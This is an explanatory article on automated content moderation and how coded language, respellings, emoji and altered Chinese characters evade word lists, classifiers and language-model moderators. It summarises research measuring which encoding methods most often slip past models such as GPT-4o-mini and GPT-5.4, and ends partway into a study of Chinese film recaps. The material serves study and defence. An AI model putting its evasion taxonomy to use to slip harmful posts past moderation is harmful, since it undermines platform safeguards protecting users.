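# Evasion of automated content moderation by coded language and altered images

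## How automated moderation decides, and what counts as evasion

Content moderation is deciding which posts on an online platform stay up, come down or circulate to fewer people. Moderators of early email lists did this entirely by hand, an approach that *TAR on Social Media* (2021), a paper that applies lawyers' document-review methods to moderation, calls the oldest. Modern platforms have too many posts for hand review alone. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*, a news item on the company's enforcement report. Platforms therefore run automated checks on posts before human reviewers see them, or in place of human review. Some users change their words or pictures to get past these checks, and whether a change works depends on the kind of check.

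### Three kinds of automated check

The simplest check compares the text of a post with a list of restricted words and acts on any match. Word lists are cheap to run, and anyone can see why they flagged a post. But they ignore context, so a list that contains an insult will flag someone who quotes the insult to complain about it. It will also miss the same insult with one letter changed. *TAR on Social Media* describes keyword filters as prone to embarrassing mistakes and to countermeasures by users.

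A classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. Engineers train it on posts that people have labeled as violating or permitted, then use it to score unlabeled posts. Platforms run many classifiers; Meta's *How enforcement technology works* mentions some that look for nudity in photos and others that process text. Because a classifier responds to the whole combination of words or pixels, it can catch an insult that isn't on any list. However, it is limited by its training examples. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) points out that generalizations from one region's posts may fit another culture badly, and that a new category of violation requires more manual work before a classifier can handle it. The same delay helps new code words escape detection.

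Platforms now also moderate with large language models, which can apply a written rule to a post. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta claims that its newer systems can follow fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. However, the example it gives there is a fake sporting-goods shop that the system caught from the combination of a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address. The claim about slang is so far supported only by Meta's own statement.

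In matching, the platform stores items it has already judged to be violating, and software checks whether a new post contains one of them. To catch cropped or recompressed copies, the software compares perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly. The software does not judge what a picture shows, so a newly taken picture passes even if it breaks the rules, because the store holds nothing like it. Matching also runs into trouble when a known picture appears in a new setting. *TAR on Social Media* notes that reposts, screenshots and embedding complicate moderation, since a news report may reproduce the same image that a propagandist first posted.

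### From a score to an action

At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* describes a similar choice. The platform either puts the post in a queue for human moderators, possibly a faster queue or one handled by an expert, or deletes it without further review. It reserves deletion without review for more serious violations.

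In an example with invented numbers, a nurse posts a photo showing how to check a breast for lumps, on a platform that forbids nudity but allows health education. The caption contains a word on the platform's list for sexual content, but a hit on that list only selects the post for closer checking. The photo's hash isn't close to any stored hash, so matching finds nothing. The nudity classifier scores the photo 0.8 out of 1. The platform deletes photos that score 0.95 or more, sends those from 0.6 up to 0.95 to a reviewer, and leaves the rest up. A reviewer therefore checks the post, recognizes it as health education, and leaves it up. The platform would have deleted the photo before a reviewer saw it if it had scored 0.97, and left it up without review if it had scored 0.5.

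Many platforms add a milder action, reduced reach: the post stays up but the platform recommends it less or ranks it lower.

The two cut-offs in the nurse's case are thresholds, meaning the score or distance at which the system acts. A classifier acts when the score is high enough, and a matching system acts when the distance between two hashes is small enough. Passing the nurse's photo to a reviewer is escalation, which means sending a case from a check that uses few resources to one that uses more.

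The more expensive check is usually a human reviewer, and reviewers are scarce. According to Meta's *Detecting violations*, the company employs or contracts over 15,000 reviewers and uses its technology to order their cases. Posts reach reviewers when the technology is uncertain or when a user complains. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) says reviewers handle cases where the technology misses something or needs more input. YouTube tells its users that human reviewers examine flagged videos around the clock. According to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*, TikTok's safety staff take complex and disputed cases, including reported ones.

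Increasingly, another machine does the more expensive check. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes how Meta uses language models to take posts out of the human review queue when the company is sure they break no rule. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta would send more of its human review requests to such models by the end of the year. Meta has promised that people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. That promise is hard to reconcile with Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026), which reported in July that Facebook and Instagram users were losing accounts by mistake and that often the only way to appeal was through more AI.

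### Two errors and one threshold

An automated check makes a false negative when it lets a violating post through and a false positive when it flags a permitted one. No threshold avoids both errors in practice, because some permitted posts score higher than some violating ones. For example, a nudity classifier may score the nurse's photo high because it resembles pornography, and score some pornography low because it resembles art.

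If the system acts on a post when its score *s* is at or above a threshold *t*, the false negative rate is the share of violating posts with *s* < *t*, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted posts with *s* ≥ *t*. Raising *t* increases the false negative rate or leaves it unchanged, and decreases the false positive rate or leaves it unchanged. Lowering *t* does the opposite.

This trade-off is worse when violations are rarer. In another invented example, 500 of 100,000 posts break a rule. With a high threshold, the classifier flags 300 of the 500 violations and, by mistake, 100 permitted posts. With a lower threshold, it flags 450 violations and 1,500 permitted posts. The platform now misses 50 violations instead of 200, but about three in four of its flags are wrong, up from one in four. Most flags are wrong even though the classifier flags only about 1.5% of permitted posts,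 because permitted posts far outnumber violations.

A better classifier can reduce both errors at once because it separates the two groups of scores more widely, whereas moving the threshold only swaps one error for the other. Meta's recent changes include something like each. In January 2025 its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that automated scanning for every kind of violation had produced too many mistakes, and the company limited it to serious offenses. Mistakes fell, but Social Media Today pointed out that Meta was also removing far less, which would by itself lower the number of mistakes. In 2026 Meta reported that, in its own early-stage tests, its new systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%.

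### How much the automated tier removes

TikTok publishes the clearest counts. The table combines its figures for three quarters from Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, IT-Online and allAfrica, which all draw on the company's enforcement reports. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Automated share | Later reinstated |
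|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87.0% | 8.4 million (4.8%) |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 96.7% | 8.8 million (4.8%) |
| April–June 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million | 97.4% | 6.3 million (3.3%) |

TikTok's non-automated removals fell from about 22.7 million to about 5 million in half a year. The counts don't show whether automation removed the posts first or TikTok gave people less of this work. The "global" totals may also leave out the US, a large market, because *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that TikTok's US business now reports its own enforcement data.

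Two of TikTok's other numbers are easy to misread. Of the videos it removed in April–June, the company removed 99.5% before any user reported them. This figure doesn't measure how many violating videos TikTok missed. In an April 2026 statement, TikTok (2026) also cited its reinstatement rate, under 5%, as a measure of accuracy. Reinstatements include only the mistakes that TikTok reviewed again and acknowledged. They leave out mistaken removals that users never contested, so the rate is better read as a minimum estimate of TikTok's errors.

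Meta avoids this problem by measuring its mistakes through sampling. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of posts acted on that broke the rules. Reviewers relabel samples of those posts, and a third reviewer decides when two disagree. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, precision at the end of the first half of 2026 averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. These figures cover decisions by people as well as by machines.

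Meta has also published a much smaller figure for wrongful removals. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put them at less than 0.1% of everything users posted. Both figures can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of posts in total. The smaller figure is the likelihood that any given post is wrongly removed, while the precision figure shows how likely it is that a post already removed was taken down by mistake. Both can change over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

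To track false negatives, Meta reports prevalence, the share of views that go to violating material, which it estimates from a random sample. For adult nudity on Facebook, the estimate fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but changes in measurement can also affect the estimate. The same statistic for Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. Meta also announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, so part of the later fall could come from the new method.

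YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. That total does not separate automated from human detection.

### What counts as evasion

In content moderation, evasion means changing a post's form while keeping its meaning for the intended audience. A user who removes the offending claim has complied, because the post's meaning has changed. If the system misses a violating post in its original wording, that is an ordinary false negative rather than evasion.

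People evade each kind of check differently. An altered spelling of a restricted word or tag, which researchers call a lexical variant, no longer matches the entry on a word list. A paraphrase or euphemism can lower a classifier's score below the threshold. Editing an image can move its hash too far from the stored hash to count as a match. Wording that people understand but automated moderation does not is called algospeak.

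People use coded language and altered images for different reasons. Some spread prohibited material and want a false negative. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reported that Meta was deploying AI against covert ads, which look harmless to escape detection. Others discuss permitted subjects and fear a false positive. A nurse who misspells "breast" in her caption is trying to prevent a mistake that the platform would also want to avoid. Her fear may be out of proportion if the risk of such a mistake is below 0.1% for the average post, but Meta's global figure includes holiday photos and birthday greetings and does not show the risk for a health educator. A third group copies the spellings they see in their feeds and may never have thought about a filter.

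The dealer, the nurse and the imitator can all use the same altered spelling, so the spelling is poor evidence of bad intent. A platform that adds it to its word list will catch all three.

### What the person on the other side can see

How precisely someone can evade a check depends on what they know about it. Researchers distinguish between white-box and black-box access. A tester with white-box access knows the full workings of the system, including the model's internal parameters, and can calculate which small change will lower a score most. A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Some black-box tests return a numerical score for every input, so the tester can tell whether a change helped a little even when the post still fails the check.

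An ordinary user sees less than that, because the platform shows only an outcome and no score. Some outcomes are hard to notice. A post with reduced reach looks the same to its author as a post that few people liked. Removal is the most informative outcome. YouTube emails the creator of a removed video and in most cases offers an appeal, and TikTok notifies the account owner when it confirms a violation. But a user who knows which rule the platform applied may not know which word or image triggered the check, or whether a word list, a classifier, a hash match or a reviewer made the decision.

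A post that stays up is even weaker evidence of evasion. Of the videos TikTok removed in the second quarter of 2026, 92.7% came down within 24 hours of posting, so about one in fourteen stayed up longer. If someone respells a word in a removed post and the new version stays up until evening, the respelling may have got past a filter. But the original may equally have come down because another user reported it, in which case the spelling made no difference.

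## How altered wording gets past text classifiers, and how it is detected

Readers can easily tell that "seggs" in a caption about contraception means "sex", because the two words sound alike. Whether automated moderation catches the respelling depends on what the software can compare it with. A word list contains fixed spellings, while a trained classifier learns from older posts that people have labeled. A language model learns from a vast range of text, which may include explanations of the respelling.

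### Why new spellings and new words get through

A word list compares strings of characters and has no information about how words sound, so an entry for "sex" doesn't match "seggs". Moderators can add "seggs", but they then have to add "s3x" and every later spelling, each after people have started using it. They can also loosen the match, for example by searching for the restricted word inside longer strings, but a search for "sex" then flags ordinary words such as "Essex", "Sussex" and "sextant".

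A trained classifier needs no exact entry, but it depends on its examples. In logistic regression, one of the simplest designs, training gives each word a weight. The weight is positive if the word points toward a violation and negative if it points away from one. To score a post, the classifier adds the weights of its words to a constant *b* and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

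*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …))

Suppose *b* is −1, "sex" has a weight of 2, and the other words in the caption have weights near zero. The total is 1 and the score is 0.73. If the user writes "seggs" instead, and that word never appeared in the training posts, the classifier has no weight for it, so the total is −1 and the score is 0.27. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 flags the first caption but not the second, although both mean the same thing.

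More elaborate classifiers also use word fragments and word order, so a caption that mentions seggs, condoms and a bedroom may still score high. They have much less evidence when a new term appears among innocuous words. "Unalive", which people use for "kill" or "dead", combines a common prefix with "alive", a common and fairly positive word. If a classifier was trained before the term spread, its training data has no labeled posts that connect the term with death, so the term gets through until engineers retrain the model on posts that do.

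*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) showed that small spelling changes cut the toxicity scores Google's Perspective service gave to nine insulting comments from 79–91% to 2–20%. Versions with the insults negated still scored 65–84%. When the research for *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) began, the service had not significantly improved, the paper reports. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, will close the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

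### Why a common word with a new meaning is hardest

Some people use ordinary words as code, such as "accountant" for "sex worker", and these are harder to detect than respelled or invented words because they don't look unusual. A spelling checker won't catch "accountant", and a word list that includes it will also flag posts about real accountants. A trained classifier has probably processed many such posts, all labeled harmless, so its training lowers the harm score of a post that uses the word as code. Only the rest of the post, or knowledge of how a particular community uses the word, can reveal the coded meaning.

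Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured how much harder such words make it for language models to recognize misinformation. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified as such, and had it pick out the words that most influenced its classification. A researcher then altered one to five of those words per sentence in seven ways, including respelling, paraphrase, emoji and code words. Seven language models judged whether each of the resulting 700 sentences contained misinformation.

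Code words evaded detection far more often than respellings. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, still flagged over 80% of the sentences when five words had unfamiliar spellings, but it missed about 80% when four words were replaced with code words. Based on fitted curves, half the sentences escaped detection at about 2.7 code words, compared with 4.4 paraphrased words. Code words and paraphrases were also the hardest to decode. When asked to restore the original wording, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 40% of cases with a single code word, but it restored most respelled words however many the sentence contained.

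These numbers are not a reliable measure of how often evasion succeeds, because the researcher chose the code words for the experiment, so no community had learned them, and no people took part in the comprehension test. A sentence with four of its main words replaced may no longer convey its original claim to anyone, in which case a model that passes it has made no mistake. The experiment is better evidence of which alterations are difficult for language models than of how many coded posts get past them in practice.

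### Eleven ways to hide a meaning

Research on coded wording has produced many overlapping lists of tricks, most for one language or one platform. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tried to build a single list that would cover them all. They sorted expressions by how a reader gets from the written form back to the meaning, rather than by topic or the writer's purpose. They worked in four rounds, alternating between earlier research and real posts, and stopped when a fresh sample of 300 posts required no new main class. The resulting list has 11 classes and 33 subtypes.

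In four of the classes, the spelling or sound gives the reader clues to the meaning. Orthographic transformation changes the letters, as in "s3x". Phonetic substitution keeps the sound, as in "seggs" or "not see" for "Nazi". Formal compression shortens an expression, as in "DV" for "domestic violence". It fits this group less well, because readers who don't know an abbreviation can't always guess its meaning. Morpho-lexical encoding builds a new word out of recognizable parts, such as "covidiot", and "unalive" also fits this class.

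Formal encoding systems alter words according to a rule. "Ex-say" is "sex" in Pig Latin, and "1312" gives the positions in the alphabet of the letters in ACAB, an anti-police slogan. Anyone who knows the rule can decode the text exactly, but it means little to other readers.

Another four classes depend on shared knowledge. In conventional sign reassignment, an existing word or symbol acquires a second meaning, as "accountant" did. Referential alias encoding gives a person or company another name, such as "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos. Semantic circumlocution refers to the subject indirectly, with a euphemism like "passed away" or a vague phrase like "that kind of content". Metaphorical and metonymic encoding names something that resembles the real subject or is closely associated with it, as "the bottle" can stand for drinking.

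Pictorial and symbolic encoding uses emoji and other signs. Firoozfar's team show a TikTok search for "pornstar" that returned no results, next to a post that used three emoji for the same term. The last class, cross-linguistic transformation, puts the expression into another language or script, as when an English speaker writes "muerte" for "death".

People also combine these methods. Of the 1,737 coded expressions the team found in its main test, 257 belonged to more than one class. One was "161", in which the digits stand for the letters AFA, short for Anti-Fascist Action. A detector that only has a list of known expressions needs a separate entry for each combination, but one that works from the classes could in principle decode "161" in two steps.

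### How well language models detect coded posts

Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether their classes help a language model find coded wording. They gathered 1,400 TikTok captions from March to May 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from October 2025 to January 2026, all in English. Two trained annotators independently read every post, decided whether it contained coded language and marked the exact words. They assigned classes only afterwards, so the taxonomy did not affect what they counted as coded. Their agreement on whether a post was coded was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

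The annotators labeled 44.8% of the posts as containing coded language after settling their disagreements. The team had deliberately included many posts with terms that earlier studies linked to coded wording, because a purely random sample might have contained too few examples for testing. The percentage therefore does not estimate how common coded language is on TikTok or Bluesky.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 then classified the posts. Each model received six versions of the same instructions. One had no taxonomy, four had taxonomies from earlier research, and one had the new taxonomy. Everything else stayed the same, including four worked examples. The table gives the share of posts that each model classified correctly, along with results from a second test on Chinese restaurant and business reviews.

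| Test | Model | No taxonomy | Four earlier taxonomies | New taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | GPT-5.4 | 0.785 | 0.766–0.805 | 0.843 |
| English posts | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.788–0.823 | 0.832 |
| English posts | DeepSeek V4 | 0.798 | 0.777–0.807 | 0.828 |
| Chinese reviews | GPT-5.4 | 0.583 | 0.634–0.664 | 0.700 |
| Chinese reviews | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.719 | 0.726–0.769 | 0.807 |
| Chinese reviews | DeepSeek V4 | 0.549 | 0.601–0.619 | 0.629 |

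On the English posts, the new taxonomy improved GPT-5.4 by 5.8 percentage points, DeepSeek V4 by 3 and Sonnet 4.6 by 1. Sonnet was the best of the three without the taxonomy, so it may have had less room to improve.

Two of the four earlier taxonomies lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy below its result with no taxonomy. Firoozfar and colleagues think that a list helps only if it covers enough of the methods people use, and one of their results supports this. With no taxonomy, GPT-5.4 flagged 59% of the posts that contained a rule-based code. With a taxonomy built from TikTok data, which had no close equivalent for such codes, it flagged 32%. A plausible explanation is that the model treated the list as complete and dismissed whatever was missing from it.

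The new taxonomy helped mostly by increasing recall, the share of coded posts that a model flags. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 60% to 77%, while the share of ordinary posts that it flagged by mistake rose from about 7% to 10%. That trade-off is good in a sample where almost half the posts are coded, but it might not be on a platform where few are. If one post in a hundred were coded, a model with these rates would correctly flag 77 posts out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. The real figure could be higher, since many of the ordinary posts in the sample probably contained innocent terms that looked suspicious, and random posts are easier to classify. Firoozfar and colleagues say that the results don't justify automatic enforcement.

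Even a correct flag doesn't show whether a post breaks a rule. The models were instructed to look for hidden meanings on sensitive subjects, so they would be correct to flag a nurse's caption that uses "seggs" to mean "sex", even if the caption breaks no rule.

### What the trained classifiers' scores show

For comparison, the team trained two conventional classifiers on the English posts. One was a logistic regression of the kind described above, which weighted words by how distinctive they were, and the other used short sequences of letters. The team tested them on posts collected with different keywords from those used to collect the training posts. They scored 0.681 and 0.684. Labeling every post "not coded" would have scored 0.552, the share of posts that were not coded.

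The large gap between 0.68 and GPT-5.4's 0.785 without a taxonomy fits the explanation that trained classifiers miss new terms because they mostly learned particular words, which helps little once the words change. A language model can use the rest of the sentence and its general knowledge of slang, euphemism and wordplay.

But the comparison favors the language models. The team withheld keywords from the classifiers, while the language models' training text probably contained many of the same expressions, along with explanations of them. People have been writing about "unalive" and "seggs" for years. The gap therefore shows the value of broad prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that a language model can decode an expression that nobody had used before its training ended. The classifiers were also simple and had fewer than 2,000 posts to learn from, and a platform with millions of labeled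 posts would presumably do better.

The results by class give a better indication of which kinds of expression are hard to detect. For each kind, the table shows the share of English posts containing it that GPT-5.4 flagged.

| How the reader recovers the meaning | Class | Posts | No taxonomy | New taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling or sound | Orthographic transformation | 151 | 80% | 94% |
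| Spelling or sound | Phonetic substitution | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Spelling or sound | Formal compression | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Spelling or sound | Morpho-lexical encoding | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| A rule | Formal encoding systems | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Shared knowledge | Conventional sign reassignment | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| Shared knowledge | Referential alias encoding | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Shared knowledge | Semantic circumlocution | 135 | 65% | 76% |
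| Shared knowledge | Metaphor and metonymy | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Pictures | Pictorial and symbolic encoding | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Another language | Cross-linguistic transformation | 10 | 40% | 80% |

With the new taxonomy, GPT-5.4 did worst on conventional sign reassignment, the class that includes common words with new meanings. This agrees with the experiment on COVID-19 sentences, although here the expressions came from real posts and two people had understood them. Changes to letters were among the easiest to find.

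Several of these percentages are based on a few dozen posts, and the comparison favors the new taxonomy because the annotators labeled the expressions with its classes. A post also counts as found even if the model flagged it because of something other than the code. When Firoozfar and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.4 had marked the coded words themselves, not just the post, its result for rule-based codes fell from 95% to 45%.

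### The test on Chinese reviews

Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy, developed on English posts, also worked on other text. They used 800 Google Maps reviews in Chinese, 392 with coded language and 408 without, which a different group had collected and labeled. In one of that group's examples, a phrase that literally reads "newspaper eat" means "not tasty". Even without being adapted to Chinese, the taxonomy gave the highest accuracy for all three models, 8 to 12 points higher than with no taxonomy.

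In Chinese, the models also did better with each earlier taxonomy than with none, even the taxonomies that had made results worse in English. This is evidence against the idea that an incomplete list is worse than none. The effect of an incomplete list may depend on how well the model does unaided, and without a taxonomy all three models were less accurate in Chinese than in English. GPT-5.4 flagged only 17% of the coded reviews without a taxonomy and 42% with the new one. DeepSeek V4 went from 12% to 26%, and Sonnet 4.6 from 54% to 79%. Switching between these models could therefore change a platform's detection rate more than adding any taxonomy would.

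### Altered text in moderation systems that people use

Laboratory tests of general-purpose models do not show how a working moderation system behaves. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool that the live-video platform Twitch offers streamers for holding back unwanted chat messages. The researchers set up private streams, sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets into the chat, and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked at its strictest setting.

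AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments. On two datasets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotype and insinuation, it blocked 6–7%. When the researchers replaced neutral group names with slurs in 110 hateful comments that had got through and contained no slurs, AutoMod blocked all of them. Twitch describes the tool as using machine learning, but in these tests it behaved much like a word-list filter.

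Like a word list, Twitch's AutoMod also struggled with altered spellings. Shukla and colleagues made six kinds of small alterations to 50 sensitive phrases without changing their meaning, and the share that AutoMod caught fell from 100% to 4% for some kinds. But it caught nearly every altered version of certain very common slurs, including the n-word. Twitch may have put more work into the words that cause the most trouble, though the researchers could only observe AutoMod's outputs.

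AutoMod usually let through hateful messages without slurs, and it also blocked legitimate speech. The researchers had a language model use 20 sensitive phrases in educational or empowering statements, which Twitch's guidelines allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

Other moderation systems have similar problems to Twitch's. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five services that companies pay to score text for moderation. All five let through too much implicit hate in coded messages and flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", which puts posts by and about that group at greater risk of being wrongly flagged.

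Slang causes similar trouble for language models. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language*, found that four leading models often failed to detect harassment disguised in the slang of people born between 2010 and 2024. Stronger models released since then may do better.

### Altered Chinese characters

Newer models do not solve the problem in every script. Many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts that are themselves characters. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). If a writer puts 力 and 口 side by side, a person sees roughly the same shape and reads "add". A language model receives a separate code for each character, and the codes for 力 and 口 have no built-in connection with the code for 加.

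In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on text altered in this way or with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. They compared each model's decisions on the original and altered versions of a text, in 176,916 pairs. To check that the alterations were readable, they showed two people altered characters without any surrounding text, and the two identified 99% correctly.

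After the alterations, the models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the harmless ones. They kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals. Altering the important words, such as an insult or its target, did more damage than altering the rest of the sentence. But altering only the rest of the sentence still reversed about 18% of the correct decisions, even though the insult was unchanged. Altering both raised the share of missed harmful texts by 12.5 points.

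Overall accuracy, though, fell by only 5 points, because many decisions changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. The alterations made the models erratic more than consistently lenient, so a user would find it hard to predict whether a particular post will get through.

The labels in this test are also less reliable than those in Firoozfar's. Two people independently checked all 980 source texts, and their agreement before they resolved their differences had a kappa of only 0.33. The models agreed with the final labels on only about 65% of the unaltered texts in a smaller subset. Comparing each model's results before and after alteration removes part of this problem, so the drop is more trustworthy than any model's absolute score.

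### Repairs and their limits

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues suggested two defenses: running a spelling checker over each post before scoring it, or training the classifier on altered versions of restricted words. They expected the spelling checker to produce more false alarms, and doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word. Neither method does much about coded words such as "accountant", which is spelled correctly and is likely to pass.

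Language models are easier to fix, since developers can change their instructions without retraining them. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, warning a model that the text might be disguised increased the share of correct decisions that survived alteration by only 1 to 1.5 points. Giving the model an image of the text, so that it could use the shapes of the characters, helped with symbols from other scripts but made things worse for characters split into parts. Firoozfar's taxonomy helped more than a warning, at least on English and Chinese posts with a natural mixture of coded expressions, perhaps because it describes how to recover a hidden meaning instead of only warning that there may be one.

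A system that gets better at detecting disguised text also risks treating unusual writing as suspicious. Wang and colleagues warn against using odd-looking text as evidence of harm, because dialect, creative typography and mixed scripts also look odd to a model. Firoozfar and colleagues make a similar point about intent, and suggest using their taxonomy for early screening, then having other models or human reviewers judge whether the decoded message is harmful.

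Running a language model on every post costs more than running a small classifier, so a platform may use the language model only on posts that the classifier flags as doubtful. But in the example of the caption about contraception, the respelling lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.27. If the platform sends the language model only posts that score above 0.5, the model never receives the post, which it could have decoded.

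## Who alters their wording, and what they believe about the filter

People who write "seggs" in a caption rarely know whether the platform would have penalized them for "sex". They rely on their own past removals, other people's stories and the spellings they see in their feeds. An altered word is therefore much better evidence of what its writer believes about moderation than of what the platform filters.

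### From censorship euphemisms to "algospeak"

The practice is older than TikTok. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Chinese internet users built up a large stock of euphemisms decades ago to get past keyword censorship. Zhao describes how a few people's tactic against political censorship became a routine habit on many subjects. Kendra Calhoun, a linguistic anthropologist, told Yates (2024), in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, that English speakers also used "accountant" for "sex worker" before TikTok helped the term reach new communities.

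TikTok distributes videos mainly through its "For You" page, where an algorithm picks what each person sees, so even creators with many followers can't count on reaching them. This gave users a new reason to worry about their wording, as Taylor Lorenz wrote in a 2022 Washington Post article excerpted by The Living Library. She called the code words that users adopted in response "algospeak".

People now use some of these words in places where no algorithm moderates the text. "Unalive" spread from a children's Spider-Man cartoon to TikTok communities that discuss mental health and were trying to avoid censorship, according to WBUR (2026). Adam Aleksic, a linguist who wrote a book about algospeak, told the Illinois broadcaster WILL that a Seattle museum used the word in a text about the musician Kurt Cobain's death, and that schoolchildren use it in essays on *Hamlet*.

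### What TikTok creators say about their reasons

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 creators about why they alter words. The creators were aged 19 to 32 and had 14,000 to 554,000 followers. Fifteen lived in the US, and 16 were White. The researchers found them by searching TikTok for known code words, so all of them already used algospeak. The interviews can therefore show why people alter words, but not how many do.

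Most of the 19 creators interviewed had received at least one violation from TikTok. Some had lost videos, some had temporarily been unable to upload, and a few had lost access to their accounts. They said the posts that drew violations were harmless. A queer creator said TikTok always took down posts in which they reclaimed an anti-gay slur, so they began to spell it with a letter and a picture. A sex educator used a peach emoji to avoid a nudity violation. The researchers had only the creators' descriptions, so they couldn't check whether the words the creators later altered had triggered the removals.

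Five creators also believed TikTok had shadowbanned them, meaning it had reduced the reach of their posts without telling them. Three others were skeptical and thought people sometimes blame a shadowban when a video simply gets fewer views than they hoped. One of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

Calhoun and Fawcett's study of TikTok, *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), found that creators most often alter words about race, gender and sexuality. Many of its examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. Calhoun told Yates that people of all backgrounds alter words, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalized groups. She also said there were no public statistics on how TikTok's moderation affects different groups, so outsiders can't compare these fears with actual removal rates.

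The fear is worth taking seriously even without those statistics. A lesbian creator needs the word "lesbian" to talk about her own life, whereas a cook or a gardener can go for years without using a word that might worry a moderator. In the test described earlier, Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services often relied on words that name a group. TikTok wasn't one of those services, but BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) recalls documents leaked in 2019 that instructed TikTok moderators to suppress posts by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok said at the time that this had been a "blunt" measure against bullying and that it had already ended it.

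Calhoun and Fawcett found that altering words had spread to posts at little risk of censorship, where people do it to be creative, to comment on society or to show which side they are on. "Le dollar bean" began when TikTok's text-to-speech voice mispronounced "le$bean", a disguised spelling of "lesbian". A lesbian couple posted the result, and other lesbians on TikTok adopted it as a name for themselves.

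### What altered wording costs the speaker

Several of the creators Klug and colleagues interviewed said their viewers found algospeak funny. But for six of them, the benefits didn't make up for the frustration of having to use it. One said that creators "spend more time trying to dodge this little community guidelines bot" than making useful videos.

Some sex educators say they have run into the false positives that the nurse in the earlier example feared. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* describes an educator named Plumb, who altered words such as "sex" and "vulva" after TikTok repeatedly flagged her videos. She also lost her account over the flags.

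Codes can also confuse the people a speaker wants to reach. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, told BBC News that TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in a single day in August 2025. Instagram and YouTube left the same videos up. TikTok rejected his appeals, and he couldn't work out which rule he had broken. He began calling Epstein "the Island Man", but much of his audience didn't know whom he meant. Other people avoid a subject altogether, so counting altered words misses them.

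### What 200,000 film recaps contain

Zhao measured how often people alter words and which words they choose when nobody is asking them about it, neither of which interviews can show. Zhao studied Chinese film recaps, short videos in which a narrator retells a film's plot over clips. Recaps suit this purpose because they have a lot of text and often involve violence and sex. Creators also tend to change only the captions and leave the narration as it is, so viewers can hear the original word.

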